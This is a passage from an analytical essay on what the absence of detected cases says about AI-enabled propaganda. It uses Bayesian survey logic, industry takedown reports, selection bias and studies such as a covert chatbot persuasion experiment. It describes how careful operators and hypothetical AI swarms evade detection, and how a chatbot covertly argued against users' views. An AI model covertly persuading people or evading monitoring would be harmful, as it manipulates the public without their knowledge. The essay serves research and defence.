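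The rule also works for surveys. If 500 journalists, chosen at random from a country's 10,000, answered honestly and none had taken covert money, up to 0.6% of the profession, or 60 people, could still have done so.

### How vets show that a disease is absent

Countries that export livestock have to convince their trading partners that a disease is absent, and they can't test every animal. Veterinary epidemiologists deal with this by stating how good the search was. They first choose a design prevalence, which is the lowest level of infection they want the survey to catch. Then they calculate the survey's chance of catching it:

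search sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)ⁿ.

With a design prevalence of 1% and a test that detects 90% of infected animals, a random sample of 332 animals gives a search sensitivity of 95%. If all 332 test negative, the authorities can say that a survey like this would probably have found the disease if at least 1% of animals were infected. The result is much less informative about rarer infection, because the search sensitivity for a prevalence of 0.1% is only 26%.

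The conclusion also goes out of date. After the survey, someone who began at even odds should be about 95% confident that the disease is absent (below 1% prevalence). If infected animals have a 10% chance of entering the country each year, that confidence falls to about 86% a year later. Authorities therefore keep testing, and combine surveys with slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports.

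A team monitoring propaganda could publish a similar statement, for example that its monitoring of French-language posts on X in March had an 80% chance of catching any operation that ran at least 50 accounts for two weeks, and that it caught none. The team could estimate the 80% by planting test networks. If it caught 16 of 20, the 95% interval would run from 56% to 94%. If the odds were even beforehand that one such operation existed, the probability that it had escaped detection would be 17%, or between 6% and 31% over that interval.

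Unlike a cattle virus, propaganda operators can learn how monitoring works and deliberately change their methods, so the 80% figure would need regular retesting. It would still be a big improvement, because OpenAI, Meta and Google list the operations they found but publish no such figure. Without one, readers cannot use the absence of a case from their reports to estimate the probability that none exists.

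### The argument that AI propaganda has been minor

After the 2024 elections many observers concluded that the fears about AI propaganda had been exaggerated. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Companies and researchers expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024, so they looked for it.
2. They found little that mattered.
3. Most of the AI-enabled operations exposed since then have been crude and have reached few real people.
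4. Somebody would have noticed a large, effective operation.
5. AI propaganda has therefore had only a minor effect so far.

People were looking for AI-enabled influence operations that year. A record number of elections took place, and AI companies publicly prepared for them. But the search was uneven, since X published almost nothing about the networks it removed.

The companies that did report had consistent findings. In May 2024, Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said that Meta had not yet seen adversaries make a "disruptive use" of generative AI, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, collects the industry's statements from the end of that year. Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". Anthropic put election-related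 activity at under 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before that vote, and Meta's image generator had refused 590,000.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the claim than Meta's verdict. Anthropic's figure is a share of the use of one company's products, and presumably includes many ordinary questions about voting. The refusals show that many people wanted such pictures, most of them probably for fun, but not how many went on to use another tool. Meta's verdict is more relevant because Meta's investigators were looking for covert networks, but it rests mainly on what they found on Meta's own services.

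Graphika's report is the fullest account of the crude operations. Its main cases include the Russian campaigns Doppelganger and CopyCop, the Chinese network Spamouflage, and a pro-India campaign that impersonated celebrities. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still had an AI tool's watermark. AI let the operators work faster and on a larger scale but did not improve the material. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles contained the AI prompts that had produced them. The researchers judge that earlier predictions of sophisticated AI propaganda were "largely overstated", and that the campaigns' reach among real people who find the content for themselves remains limited.

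The case of Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, shows that how far an operation seems to reach can depend on how reach is measured. The network had at least 30 channels with AI voiceovers, about 4,500 videos and 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 views per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless conclude that the videos failed to gain organic engagement.

OpenAI's assessments fit the same pattern. It put "Nine-emdash Line" in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, according to a summary by the security company Anvilogic. In June 2026 OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the Chinese campaign against American data centres.

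### Which operations investigators catch

Critics of this argument reply that the crude cases are the ones investigators catch. Sober discusses a similar example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes let small fish through and catches only large fish. This would happen whether or not the lake was full of small fish, so the catch is no evidence about the small fish.

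Takedown investigations sometimes catch careful operators, but they can still make crude operations look more common than they are. If there were 100 operations, 60 of them crude with a 50% chance of exposure and 40 careful with a 5% chance, the public record would contain about 30 crude operations and 2 careful ones. Crude operations would make up about 94% of known cases, although their true share was 60%.

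Several of Graphika's cases suggest that crude operations are easier to discover. "Falsos Amigos" was a Chinese network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN while hiding their origin. One site's code contained an image URL that included the prompt used to generate its logo, and some thumbnails still displayed CGTN's logo. Removing both would have made the operator harder to identify and the AI use harder to prove. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call their cases a representative sample of documented operations, and add that sophisticated state campaigns still exist.

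The events of October 2026 are the best evidence for the objection. Few of the operations OpenAI had exposed until then rose above 1 or 2 on the Breakout Scale (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*), but "Dark Clark" reached 5 and "Bogus Bylines" reached 4.

Both operations were active long before OpenAI exposed them. Bogus Bylines had articles in print from July 2025. In March 2026, fact-checkers responded to a false TikTok video about Ecuador that OpenAI connects with Dark Clark. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to reveal that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, which the government denied. So when OpenAI published its "no breakout" finding about the data-centre campaign in June, at least two operations that were more successful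 were already under way. The finding was right about that campaign but not typical of all operations.

Two detected cases don't establish that many others are still hidden. The total depends on the chance that a careful operation is exposed, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 5%, two detections imply about 40 careful operations in total, and if it is 50%, they imply about four.

### Whether large effects leave traces

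Defenders of the argument can answer that an operation might hide its operators but can't easily hide a large effect. The best support comes from a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University explain their method in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026).

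The campaign's operators make up a story, publish it, and have influencers spread it among people who are likely to believe and repeat it. Linvill and Warren studied 11 such stories from a period of about a year and a half, most of them about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought. These stories contained words that people had rarely used about Zelensky before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the new word. That share was close to zero in the weeks before each story appeared and averaged about 8% in the week afterwards.

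That is a large effect, and the researchers found it mostly by counting messages, without needing the text of every post. If someone were counting, a campaign that had captured 8% of the discussion of a major politician would probably be noticed. The 11 stories were already well documented, so they were probably among the more successful ones, and 8% is probably higher than a typical result.

The method works only if the story contains an unusual word and researchers know which word to look for. It would not work well for the Chinese campaign against data centres, because the campaign's operators repeated a complaint about electricity bills that many Americans already had. A sudden rise in the use of a word also doesn't show who started the story, so investigators could see the whole effect and blame it on ordinary rumour.

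Some effects would not appear in counts of posts. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims to users. The video's view and share counts would not include people who learned the claims from a chatbot. But Brandt's article came out within two weeks of the video, so this route did not stay hidden for long.

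Small effects are harder to rule out. A change of one percentage point in a candidate's support could decide a close election, but an ordinary poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points. Many small operations could also add up to a substantial effect without any of them producing a visible jump. The defence is convincing for campaigns that get a large share of public attention but weak for small changes in opinion, which analysts would have trouble detecting even if they knew exactly when the campaign had started.

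### Warnings about AI swarms

A newer worry is that the past may be a poor guide because AI agents will run the campaigns themselves. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
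- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

They argue that human labour limited earlier influence operations. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran an operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Its paid staff could produce and test only a limited number of messages. An AI swarm could run thousands of personas around the clock, test variations of a message, and spread the ones that work.

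It could also defeat the usual way of finding coordinated accounts, which is to look for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. Agents that use local slang and post at irregular hours would give investigators fewer similarities to find. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present the harms as conditional and mention things that might reduce them. For example, people may become more sceptical or return to professional news outlets, and platforms lose money if many users leave.

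Nobody seems to have detected such a swarm. In October 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and a different group of colleagues published *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, on the risks for Africa. It reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. A year earlier, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy thought the leaked GoLaxy documents suggested that some operators want sophisticated, large-scale AI campaigns, but they had seen no compelling evidence of one.

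Other assessments question how much swarms could achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert people in laboratory studies, but that real-world evidence is limited. It also notes theoretical work and simulations in which the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people limit the effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

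The lack of sightings is weaker evidence against swarms than against older kinds of network, because a swarm that worked as described would be harder to see. If ten swarms existed and each had a 5% chance of being exposed, all ten would escape about 60% of the time, so finding none would lower a 50% probability that they exist only to 37%. But the 5% is a guess. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose testing detection software on simulated swarms inside artificial social networks, which would help replace the guess with a measurement. That measurement might still overstate the chance of detecting real swarms, whose designers could use methods that the simulation left out.

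### How many operations there are, and how much they do

The argument that AI propaganda is minor is mostly about impact, but most methods for counting operations measure prevalence. Everyone could ignore a thousand operations while a single one changed an election result, so a large number of hidden operations doesn't imply that the public is in danger.

Evidence on impact has been scarce. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to public information. Just over a third expressed fears that AI would undermine democratic decisions, and just over a fifth expressed fears that it would make influence operations easier to scale. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off surveys or experiments, for instance on whether people could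 tell AI content from human content or whether it affected their memory.

Lai and colleagues also explain why the change is hard to measure. To show that AI has increased the scale of influence operations, a researcher needs to know what operations produced before AI, and most of the older research consists of individual case studies that nobody has compiled systematically. The change is easier to measure for financial fraud because authorities were already recording losses.

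Researchers have begun to run longer experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave registered voters in three US states a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

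Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. After five weeks, only a third of its users had received any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every version. By the end, 60% had received one. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its average effect on those it reached was about 0.06, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

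This is good evidence that persuasive ability doesn't guarantee much influence in practice. It is less direct evidence about influence operations, because a fake persona on social media can raise any subject, while a helpful chatbot has to wait for an opening. But the persona has to attract an audience first, and many of the exposed operations failed to do that.

The experiment also shows how easily a small effect can escape measurement. The researchers knew who had received the treatment, had a randomly chosen comparison group, and surveyed more than 2,300 people every week for seven weeks. They still found no statistically clear effect in any weekly survey. An analyst looking for a covert campaign in national polls has none of those advantages.

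Some operations have aims other than persuading the public. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* concedes that the campaign against Sanae Takaichi drew limited engagement, then adds, "But that's not the point." The same Chinese operators also harassed individual dissidents. A hundred abusive messages to one person might do serious harm without producing any engagement that an analyst would count.

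### Why silence can't prove hidden activity

People who worry about undetected operations can make the opposite mistake of treating a lack of cases as evidence of the operators' skill. This violates Bayes's rule. If there are no operations, an accurate search is certain to find nothing, and no hypothesis can make that result more probable. Finding nothing can therefore lower the probability that hidden operations exist, or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

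The example with a 20% chance of invisibility shows why the mistake is tempting. After a search finds nothing, the researcher's probability that the ten operations exist falls from 50% to 18%. But if they do exist, the chance that they are invisible rises from 20% to 90%. Someone who looks only at the second change will see evidence of brilliant, undetectable propagandists and miss that the ten operations are now less likely to exist.

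A reason to believe in hidden operations has to come from something other than a lack of evidence, such as a leak, a measured detection rate or a witness. Suppose a leaked sales document raised the researcher's belief that the ten operations exist from 50% to 80% before the search. If the search then found nothing, that belief would fall to about 47%, which is still high enough to justify looking further.

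Even well-hidden operations have clients, staff and suppliers, and one of them may eventually talk. The rule of three can therefore put an upper limit on the number of hidden operations. If each operation has a chance p of becoming known in some way during a year and none does, the 95% upper limit is about 3/p operations. The limit is about 150 if p is 2%, and about 1,500 if p is 0.2%. If p is zero, there is no limit, but no observation could support one number over another either. Anyone who claims that thousands of operations have gone unseen should therefore say what p they assume and why it is so low.
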